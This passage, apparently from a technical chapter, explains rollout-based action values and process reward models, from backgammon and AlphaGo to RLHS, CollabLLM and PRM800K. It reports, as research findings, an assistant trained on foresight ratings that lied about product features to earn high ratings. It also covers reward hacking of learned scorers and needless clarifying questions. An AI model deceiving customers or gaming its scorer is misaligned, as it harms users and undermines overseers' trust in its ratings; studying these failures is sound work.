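2. It takes one of them in the simulator and lets π make every later choice, for both players, until the game ends. It records the result.
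3. It repeats this many times with new dice and averages the results.
4. It does the same for the other actions, then plays the one with the highest average.

Each average estimates the action value Q_π(s, a), where π is the continuation policy. If neither the task nor the policy involves chance, one run per action is enough.

Choosing every move this way is one round of policy improvement. By the performance difference lemma, the resulting player does at least as well as π overall, apart from sampling error. The theory doesn't predict how much better it will do, and the size of the gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin.

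In a game with an opponent, this guarantee covers only the opponent used in the rollouts, which is normally a copy of π. A move that works against the copy may fail against another opponent. Galperin (1994), in *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, warned that the method could fail if the program's evaluation consistently overlooked an important strategy. In Galperin's tests, rollouts always helped, and the program with rollouts beat the version without them 75% of the time.

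One round of rollouts can still miss a good plan, just as one round of ratings can. If π plays weakly after SACRIFICE, the program chooses SAFE no matter how many rollouts it runs. It would choose SACRIFICE if the improved player, which picks its moves by rollout, also played the rest of each simulated game. But every simulated move would then need its own set of rollouts, which quickly becomes too much computation to be practical.

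### Rollouts by weak backgammon players

Tesauro and Galperin started with three networks, Lin-1, Lin-2 and Lin-3, that had no hidden layer and were trained on Tesauro's expert data. The networks played at a beginner to intermediate level. Lin-2 was a copy of Lin-1 with random noise added to make it worse, and Lin-3 had a few extra hand-made inputs. The opponent was TD-Gammon 2.1, playing without lookahead.

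| Network | Points per game, alone | Points per game, with rollouts | Loss per move, alone | Loss per move, with rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin-1 | −0.52 | −0.01 | 0.0400 | 0.0124 |
| Lin-2 | −0.65 | −0.02 | 0.0665 | 0.0175 |
| Lin-3 | −0.32 | +0.04 | 0.0291 | 0.0075 |

The scores with rollouts have a standard error of about 0.02 points. Lin-1 and Lin-2 were therefore about even with TD-Gammon, and Lin-3 was probably slightly ahead. The losses per move are the average number of points a player gives up by not choosing the best move. They come from a separate test on about 800 positions for which TD-Gammon had already rolled out every legal move. TD-Gammon lost 0.0120 on this test without lookahead and 0.0084 with an extra turn of lookahead, so Lin-3 with rollouts was ahead on this test too.

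The networks that had learned from the expert were too weak to compete with TD-Gammon on their own, but good enough to play out the games used to judge which move was better. A random player was much less useful for this. Rollouts cut its loss per move from 0.330 to 0.131, still more than three times Lin-1's loss without rollouts.

The improvement took a lot of computation. A player has about 20 legal moves, and the candidates often differ by only about 0.01 points. If the result of a single game varies by about a point, the average of 10,000 games is still off by about 0.01. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that they needed at least 10,000 games per candidate, or hundreds of thousands per decision. They reduced this to tens of thousands by dropping a candidate once it was very unlikely to be the best or was practically tied with the leader. Each decision still required about a million simulated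 moves, which took 5 to 10 seconds on 32 processors of a supercomputer.

TD-Gammon's network was at least 100 times slower than the simple ones, so it couldn't play rollouts to the end in a reasonable time. Tesauro and Galperin instead stopped each simulated game after 7 or 11 steps and used the network's estimate of the resulting position. These truncated rollouts take fewer moves and need fewer repetitions, because a few moves involve less luck than a whole game. However, errors in the network's estimates affect the result.

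| Network | Loss per move, alone | With thorough truncated rollouts | With faster truncated rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.0032 (25 seconds a move) | 0.0043 (9 seconds) |
| 80 hidden units (TD-Gammon) | 0.0120 | 0.0018 (65 seconds) | 0.0027 (18 seconds) |

Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the world's best players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 per move on this test, so all four versions with rollouts may have been better than any human. But they were suspicious of the larger network's result because the same network had produced the answers used to grade it. If it overvalued some kind of position, the answers would contain the same error, and the test wouldn't count it as a mistake. The smaller network wasn't graded against its own answers, but it had the same inputs and had also learned from self-play, so it might have shared some of the larger network's errors.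 The results for the simple networks are more reliable because they also held up in thousands of complete games.

### Luck averages out, but bad play doesn't

Zare separates the errors in a rollout with an equation:

final evaluation = true value + luck + difference in skill + error in the final estimate

The final estimate matters only in truncated rollouts. Luck averages out over many games. Zare ran five rollouts of one position, of 36 games each, and got values between 0.45 and 0.60 points. A rollout of 1,440 games gave 0.532, with a margin of error of 0.013. More games would make this figure more precise, but it would still be the position's value when that program plays both sides.

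The program's mistakes often cancel because it plays both sides, but they don't cancel when one player has hard decisions and the other has almost none. Zare examined such a position, in which one side had to contain a single enemy checker. Jellyfish, a program known to play this type of position badly, valued it at 0.464 points for the side with the hard decisions. Snowie, a stronger program, valued it at about 0.50 with little lookahead and about 0.54 with more. Luck can't explain the difference, because Jellyfish had played 9,000 games. Its rollouts accurately measured how well Jellyfish itself would do from that position.

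Zare advises treating rollouts of such positions as underestimates for the side with the difficult choices. When a player compares two moves, this error can make the harder one look worse than it is. Zare also warns people not to assume they can match the program's result, because a position that Snowie can hold may be lost for someone who plays less well.

### AlphaGo: people's moves suggest, search decides

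Plain rollouts give every candidate a similar amount of attention at first. That is wasteful in Go, which has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. AlphaGo used what it had learned from people to decide which moves to examine. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they trained it:

1. A policy network learned from about 30 million positions to predict the move that a strong human player had made. It was right 57% of the time.
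2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself and learned from wins and losses. It then won more than 80% of its games against the original.
3. A value network learned to predict who would win if the improved copy played both sides.

A game has hundreds of positions, all sharing one result. When the value network trained on complete human games, it therefore memorised the results and predicted new games poorly. Silver and colleagues instead trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play.

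During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. This method builds a tree of possible continuations and spends more time on the promising ones. In each simulation, AlphaGo moves down the tree by choosing the action with the highest:

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result of the simulations so far that included that action. P is the probability the human-trained network gives the action, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.40 and another 0.04. After nine tries, the first move's bonus has shrunk to match that of the untried second move, because 0.40 / (1 + 9) = 0.04. The search will then turn to the second move unless the results so far favour the first. A low probability therefore delays a move but doesn't exclude it, which is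 how AlphaGo could find Move 37.

When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the value network estimates the result, and a much simpler policy quickly plays the game to the end. AlphaGo averages the estimate and the outcome of that game, and uses the average to update Q for every action on the path. After many simulations, it plays the move it tried most often.

Silver and colleagues tested what each part contributed, using Elo ratings, on which a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

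| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |
| Search without the policy network | 2077 |
| Search without rollouts | 2177 |
| Search without the value network | 2416 |
| Complete program | 2890 |

On this scale, the human-trained network alone would win about one game in 2,700 against the complete program. The network was still useful, since removing it from the search lowered the program's rating by about 800 points.

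Rollouts contributed a lot even though a crude policy played them. This policy predicted only 24% of human moves correctly, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. Each rollout ended with an exact score. The value network estimated the result of better play, but its estimate could be wrong. Silver and colleagues think the two worked well together because they had different weaknesses.

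The search also got better moves from the network trained only on human moves than from its improved copy. Silver and colleagues think this was because people choose a wider range of promising moves, while the copy had concentrated on one. The improved copy was the better source of training games for the value network. Human judgement was therefore most useful for choosing which moves to examine, and games between stronger players were more useful for evaluating them.

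### AlphaGo Zero: training on the results of search

A network that learns to choose the moves a search prefers can play at the search's improved level without searching, and the next search can start from there. Tesauro and Galperin had already suggested training a backgammon network on rollout results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, built AlphaGo Zero around this idea and used no human games.

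AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the final result. Before every move in a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations of tree search, without playing any of them to the end. The search gives each move a probability m(a), which is higher the more often the search tried the move. When the game is over, the program also knows the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces:

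(z − v)² − Σ m(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty for large weights

The squared term trains the estimate v to match the outcome, while the sum trains the move probabilities to match those from the search. If the network gives a move a probability of 20% and the search gives it 60%, training raises the network's probability. The search probabilities are step ratings, available long before anyone has won, but a program calculates them by looking ahead. Repeating the cycle improves the policy over many rounds without the computation needed to run rollouts inside rollouts.

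AlphaGo Zero started with random play. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. With search, it reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, the network reached 3,055, close to the 3,144 that the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui had reached with search. The network had learned much of what the older program had to work out during a game. But search still added more than 2,000 points, so even after 40 days of training, the network had not learned everything that lookahead could provide.

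Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and stayed better at predicting what people would play, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of starting to train. The human-trained network learned only which moves people had chosen, not how they would have rated the alternatives, so this comparison doesn't show how strong it would have become with expert ratings of every move.

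### Chess without search, from an engine's ratings

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network could play well without searching because it learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move it scored, which adds up to about 8,864 days on one processor.

Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways of using the Stockfish engine's knowledge to train a smaller network. The network solved 83% of puzzles after learning a score for every legal move, 78% after learning a score for each position, and 66% after learning only which move Stockfish preferred. But the same games contain about 30 times as many moves to score as positions. When the researchers gave all three methods the same number of examples, they found that the extra data explained most of the advantage of scoring every move. A person who has to spend time on each rating may therefore gain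 less from scoring every alternative than these percentages suggest.

They also held a tournament between their largest network and other chess programs, with and without search.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network, and Stockfish as its rater | 2299 | 2711 |

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and the table shows the better of their two networks. The networks differ in size and inputs, so comparisons down a column are rough. In each row, search adds 410 to 480 points.

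Later work has improved chess networks that don't search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) kept Ruoss and colleagues' setup but trained the network to spread its prediction over neighbouring scores, so that small errors were penalized less than large ones. The network then matched the puzzle results of AlphaZero searching 400 positions per move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks designed specially for chess, which Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge play better than theirs with less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines a newer network from the Leela project that reaches grandmaster level by playing its first choice of move. It won all five games against a player rated above 2100, but that rating is well below grandmaster level, so the match is weak evidence of the network's strength.

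These networks can learn from the lookahead in another engine's search, as in Ruoss and colleagues' experiment, or in their own program's search, as in the Leela project. A person's rating of a chess move reflects only as much lookahead as that person can manage.

### Rating advice after seeing a simulated outcome

Nobody has an exact simulator for what happens after someone takes advice, but a language model can predict likely consequences for a rater to look at before giving a score. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained on foresight ratings, which raters give before seeing any consequences, with models trained on hindsight ratings, which they give afterwards.

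The main experiment simulated a shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. In the foresight condition, a judge compared conversations as soon as the customer had decided. In the hindsight condition, a model first simulated what the customer would find out after the purchase, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. The customer and the judge were both language models, so no person gave any of the training ratings. Each training set contained 10,000 comparisons.

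The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. The table gives results for one of the assistants, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training ratings | Average rating | Customer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.97 | −0.71 |
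| Hindsight, simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The foresight-trained assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. It got almost perfect ratings, but at least 71% of its customers bought something unsuitable. The hindsight-trained assistant told customers when no product met their requirement.

Hindsight worked even with the smaller, less accurate simulator. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence about the product. If an assistant persuades a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated television doesn't change. The simulator may still be wrong, but the assistant can't raise its own rating by making the customer too optimistic.

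They also calculated how much a rater can miss if the simulation stops after N steps. With a discount factor of γ, later consequences can change the difference between two options by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula gives about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. Short simulations may therefore leave out a lot when consequences last a long time. The formula covers only what happens after the simulation ends, so any errors within the simulation are additional.

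Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked about the products, and got answers that one of the two models had written in advance. They decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep the product or return it.

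| Measure | Foresight-trained model | Hindsight-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the ratings given before the outcome would have found the two models equally good. OpenAI's small user trial of GPT-4o could not be expected to reveal this kind of difference.

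The study is good evidence that hindsight helps when the consequence is clear and easy to simulate. However, participants shopped to meet assigned requirements rather than their own needs. Those who bought nothing also received no further information, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their rating. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop in several stages. For example, a growing dependence on an assistant's advice is much harder to simulate than finding that a television lacks a promised feature.

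### Scoring a reply by the rest of the conversation

A clarifying question is often worth little by itself, because the user still has no answer. Its value comes from the better answer that follows. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to take this into account by continuing each conversation with a simulated user and scoring the whole of it:

score of a reply = E[R\*(conversation so far + reply + simulated continuation)]

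R\* adds points for task success and for how engaging and interactive a language-model judge rates the conversation, and subtracts points for length. The score of a reply is therefore an action value, and the model and the simulated user together form the continuation policy. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and was given the user's goal.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately but assumes that the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed. Another reply first asks what the user needs. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. An immediate test of the result gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With two or three more turns of simulated conversation, the question scored much higher, since its benefit, like that of SACRIFICE, comes only later.

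Wu and colleagues tested the approach on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the results with those from the same model when it was only instructed to ask questions.

| Measure | Original model | Instructed to ask questions | Trained on simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the document to the intended one | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
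| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when writing documents, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The reported 18.5% average improvement in task performance is relative to low starting scores. The gains over the instructed model are between 1.8 and 4 percentage points. Interactivity improved far more, which is less surprising because the training score rewarded it directly. These tests also used simulated users, so a habit that suits the simulator could raise the test scores without helping people.

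The human study is therefore more convincing. Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. User satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people took 10.4% less time. Ratings of the original model fell as conversations went on, while ratings of the trained model rose. But no participant used a model trained on immediate scores, so the study doesn't separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of extra training. The evidence for looking ahead comes from simulations, in which training on scores that included one to three future turns produced better documents than training on immediate scores. Looking two turns ahead gave the best balance of benefit and computation.

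The trained model also asked unnecessary questions. On another set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%. One participant complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### When the simulator, the score or the later play is wrong

Rollouts need a simulator that behaves like the real task. The rules of a board game provide one, but a simulated customer or user is only an approximation, and running more rollouts doesn't correct its errors. Suppose an immediate answer is worth 8 points to a user and a clarifying question leads to an answer worth 10. If simulated users always reply but a third of real users give up and get nothing, asking is really worth about 6.7 points. The average over a thousand rollouts would still be 10, so the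 model would learn to ask. Trainers can catch this only by comparing some simulated conversations with real ones.

Rollouts also need a final score that measures the right thing. In Go the score is exact. It is nearly exact for mathematical problems with known answers, which is why rollouts have become a common source of labels for reasoning steps. CollabLLM scores a document by its similarity to one existing article, so an equally good article in different words gets a lower score. Looking further ahead makes a learner better at raising the score, including by exploiting its flaws. If people base their approval on such scores, reward hacking can return even in methods designed to prevent it.

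As with human ratings, good steps score too low if the continuation policy is too weak, and risky steps score too high if it is too strong. For example, a simulated user who knows the goal and corrects every mistake may make a bad reply score well even though it would have misled a real person. The right continuation policy also changes as the learner improves during training. AlphaGo Zero dealt with this by using its latest network in every new round of search, whereas a fixed collection of rollout scores gradually becomes out of date.

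## People marking the steps of a model's reasoning

A rollout scores a step by what happens after it. A person can often judge a line of algebra without one, because the line is valid or invalid whatever comes next. This made mathematics an obvious place to try process supervision of language models. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had people mark the steps of thousands of model-written solutions, and most later step scorers build on those two experiments.

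### What annotators see and mark

Uesato and colleagues showed each annotator a school mathematics problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained something incorrect, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The researchers then labelled all earlier steps "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect".

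Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test for marking steps, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of them. The other 17 agreed 92% of the time on where the first mistake was. They found it harder to judge solutions that reached the right answer. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether such a solution was sound throughout, but most of these solutions are sound, so two people who rarely objected would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

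Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, gave annotators the correct final answer but no reference solution, so as not to bias them toward one method. There were three labels:

- Neutral: the step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify.
- Positive: the step is all of that and also makes progress toward the solution.
- Negative: anything else.

In most of the data collection, annotators stopped at the first negative step. One reason is that the meaning of "correct" is unclear after a mistake, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. For example, the next step may follow logically from a false one.

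### From step labels to one score

A process reward model is usually a language model with extra training. It takes the problem and the solution up to the end of a step, then predicts the label a person would give that step. Training raises the probability of the label the annotator chose. The trained model can then score steps that nobody has marked.

Suppose a model trained on people's step ratings gives the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4. If each number is the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the whole solution is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.342. The first error is most likely in step 3, with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.513, compared with 0.1 for step 1 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for step 2.

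Designers can also use the lowest step score, on the theory that a solution is as good as its weakest step, or only the last one. The choice can change which solution wins:

| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.95, 0.4 | 0.342 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.4, 0.95, 0.9 | 0.342 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Using the last score makes sense when each label records whether all the steps so far are correct, as the labels of Uesato and colleagues do. The last score then covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count a doubt about step 1 again at every later step. If each label covers only its own step, the last score doesn't reflect the weak first step in the bottom row.

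The product is slightly biased against long solutions. Forty sound steps that each score 0.98 have a product of only 0.45. This made little difference in practice. Lightman and colleagues tried both the product and the minimum, counting neutral labels either as good or as bad, and the four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the 500 test problems, a difference of four problems.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

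Uesato and colleagues tested whether marking steps gives better results than checking only final answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, had it write 96 solutions to each test problem, and selected one. They counted wrong final answers and had people check the solutions with correct answers for faulty reasoning.

| How the model learned | How one solution was selected | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
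|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copied people's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copied people's solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Copied people's solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training a model to copy people's solutions counts as process supervision here because it supervises every line. It made little difference to final answers but a large difference to the reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. A model rewarded only for answers correctly works out that he uses six masks a day, then writes that there are "2 days in a day", and still reaches the right answer of 12.

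The outcome-trained scorer learned only from whether the final answer was right, but it reduced reasoning errors almost as much as the step scorer did. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. The small differences at the bottom of the table mean little, because the rate of reasoning errors depends heavily on the annotator. For the step scorer, the rate was 0.5% when an error counted only if both annotators objected, and 6.5% when one objection was enough.

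The study also tested myopic optimisation directly. At each step, the program generated 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest step score and continued from it. The model then trained on the resulting solutions. When it wrote a single solution per problem, its share of wrong answers fell from 41.1% to 34.4%. Training on whole solutions picked by the outcome-trained scorer gave a lower share, 31.2%. In separate trials of choosing one step at a time, the model sometimes made the same mistake in all 96 candidates, so the scorer had no correct step to choose.

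### 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model than the DeepMind study, based on GPT-4, and harder problems from MATH, a set in the style of school competitions. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, while the DeepMind study had fewer than 10,000 labels.

They mostly showed annotators solutions that the current step scorer rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, whereas it would learn little from a solution with an obvious blunder. A smaller experiment, with a model in place of the annotators, suggested that labels on solutions chosen this way are about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

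For the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and the scorer picked one. The step scorer's pick was right 78.2% of the time. An outcome-trained scorer did noticeably worse, only slightly better than a majority vote, and the step scorer's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. It kept its lead on exams published too recently for the model to have seen them, this time with 100 solutions per question:

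| Exam | Majority vote | Outcome-trained scorer | Step scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |

The outcome-trained scorer lost to a simple vote on all three AP exams, so its advantage over voting came entirely from the competition problems.

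The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so this comparison is less clean than it looks. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which the large step scorer, rather than human annotators, labeled the same solutions in different ways. Smaller scorers trained on its step labels beat those trained on its verdicts about whole solutions, which beat those trained on final-answer checks. The researchers attribute this to credit assignment. Nearly every solution to a hard problem contains an error, so marking the whole solution wrong adds little information, while step labels show where the error is.

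They also think the results fit the DeepMind study, because in their data a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels. Step labels began to do better as the number of labelled solutions grew.

Both benchmarks have long been solved. By early 2025, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters got 83.9% of the same 500 problems right in single attempts, without a scorer choosing among 1,860 solutions. The comparison between kinds of supervision is still informative, but it is limited because the model that wrote the solutions never trained on the step scores. The scorer only ranked finished solutions, so no model was learning to exploit its mistakes.

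### Correct is not the same as useful

Two steps can both be labeled "correct" and still have different action values. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem from its current position. Restating the problem leaves that chance at 20%, while a clever substitution raises it to 70%. The steps' advantages are 0 and 0.5, but an annotator who checks only validity marks both correct because both are valid.

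At first, Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one the annotators had approved. Solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that were reasonable but made almost no progress. The researchers separated neutral from positive steps to try to record progress as well as validity, but the distinction made almost no difference in the main test. This is to be expected when a scorer picks among finished solutions, because a pointless step doesn't make the answer wrong.

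A model that maximised the sum of its step scores could gain by padding its reasoning with extra steps, much as Knox and Stone's robot gained by turning on the spot. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because no score is above 1 and so an extra step can never raise the product.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that many steps in long reasoning texts had low estimated necessity, and that the double-checks models add after reaching an answer rarely change anything of substance. Some annotation projects now have people rate usefulness directly. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), annotators judged the usefulness and correctness of each section separately.

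A model may try a wrong approach, notice the error, and learn from it which method will work. Annotators who stop at the first error don't rate the steps where the model recovers. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore distinguishes later steps that build on the mistake, which count as incorrect, from those that identify and correct it.

A great advantage of checking steps for validity rather than promise is that surprising steps needn't lose marks. One of the test problems was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solution requires several trigonometric identities in no obvious order, and the model found it in about 0.1% of its attempts. The step scorer still ranked a correct solution first, because each line followed from the one before. Raters who judged how promising each line looked might have marked it down, as the Go commentators did with Move 37. This success was hand-picked,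 though, and an instruction to mark "unreasonable" steps as negative could still lead raters to penalize surprising ones.

A scorer can also let through a false step that sounds right. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The task is to find the chance that the bags end up with the same contents. The step scorer missed the error in the model's solution, which counted five favourable outcomes out of 30, one per colour, and got 1/6. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

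### Why mathematics is a favourable case

The annotator can spot that mistake without predicting anything, whereas someone rating a sacrifice in chess or a reply to a person in distress has to predict how it will turn out.

Uesato and colleagues give another reason for marking steps. In mathematics, bad reasoning usually leads to a bad answer, so checking steps and checking answers have much the same effect on a model. In other areas, the effects can differ. For example, manipulating users may raise their reported satisfaction, so an outcome reward would encourage it, while a person marking individual actions could object.

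Validity is also harder to define outside mathematics. Opening a file is neither true nor false, and whether it was a good idea may depend on what the file contains. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently marked every step taken by agents that use tools. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. This is good, but well below the 0.915 that the DeepMind annotators reached when locating the first mistake in a math problem. The tasks and labels differ too much for an exact comparison, but *AgentProcessBench* also reports that tool use makes steps more ambiguous and annotators less consistent.

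### DeepSeek-R1 goes back to outcomes

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model trained largely without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the first version, R1-Zero, learned from rewards for correct final answers and for following a set format. The model writes 16 solutions to a question. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the solution's advantage, which applies to every word in it. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

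Step labels were supposed to improve on this crude way of assigning credit, but it worked very well. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also learned to check its work and try other approaches without anyone showing it how.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and lists three reasons for giving them up:

1. It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
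2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it costs more computation and complicates the process.

The first two are practical difficulties that better annotation might reduce. The third is more serious, and the tests in *Let's Verify Step by Step* couldn't address it because they didn't train any model to earn high scores from the scorer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit a scorer's systematic errors without reasoning any better. Even so, "inevitably" goes further than DeepSeek's evidence. The company gives no figures for its attempts and says its failures don't prove the approach can't work. It also found that step scorers are good at choosing among finished solutions, but not useful enough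 in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

That remaining use shrank as models improved. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that separate step scorers gave strong reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, little or no help in choosing an answer, and sometimes did worse than a majority vote. Having the model mark its own work was also unreliable. On one hard problem, DeepSeek-R1 marked 39 of its 64 solutions as correct, but only 10 of those were right.

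### Proofs bring the graders back

Rewarding final answers works only when a program can check them. A proof has no such answer to check, because its conclusion is known in advance and what matters is whether the steps are valid. Models trained on answers alone often wrote invalid proofs and then judged them valid. Ten months after releasing R1, DeepSeek went back to using expert graders for proofs.

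In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. A language model, the verifier, then learned to list a proof's problems and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's, provided it kept to the required format. The experts scored whole proofs rather than individual steps, which the verifier examines in its written analysis.

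A verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while listing faults that weren't there. So the experts also graded the analyses, and a second model learned from those grades to check whether the listed faults were real. With this check included in the reward, the analyses' average quality, as judged by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

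The model that writes the proofs trains on the verifier's scores. It must also assess its own proof, and its reward gives a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to the self-assessment. For a worthless proof, the model gets 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and gives the real reasons, and nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets about four times as much as a worthless proof with an honest one.

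DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking applies here, since the proof writer is again trained against a learned scorer. Shao and colleagues respond by repeatedly retraining the verifier on the writer's newest proofs, which is the extra training that the R1 team wanted to avoid. As in DAgger, new labels are collected on the learner's latest output. At first, experts labelled the proofs with the help of the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, a program labelled them without experts, by generating many analyses of each proof and keeping the faults that a majority of second checks confirmed.

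The final evaluation again relied on people. Experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90. These results required a lot of checking, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. They are good evidence that a model can improve by training on judgements of its reasoning, if those judgements are careful enough and improve as the model does.

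### Expert labels in 2026

People now mark far fewer steps than a learner trains on. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the central challenge for process reward models as getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation. Most training labels are now automatic, many of them computed from rollouts, but these can still be less accurate than human ones. PRM800K is still in use, and *SPRM* (November 2026) includes a scorer trained on it among its baselines.

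New expert labels tend to be few, expensive and more detailed. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians with doctoral-level training mark proofs of university-level problems. They dropped the rule of stopping at the first error, because a model's first error is often trivial and the one that invalidates the proof comes later. The experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a small correction would fix. The team used about 2,000 of these annotations to train a verifier.

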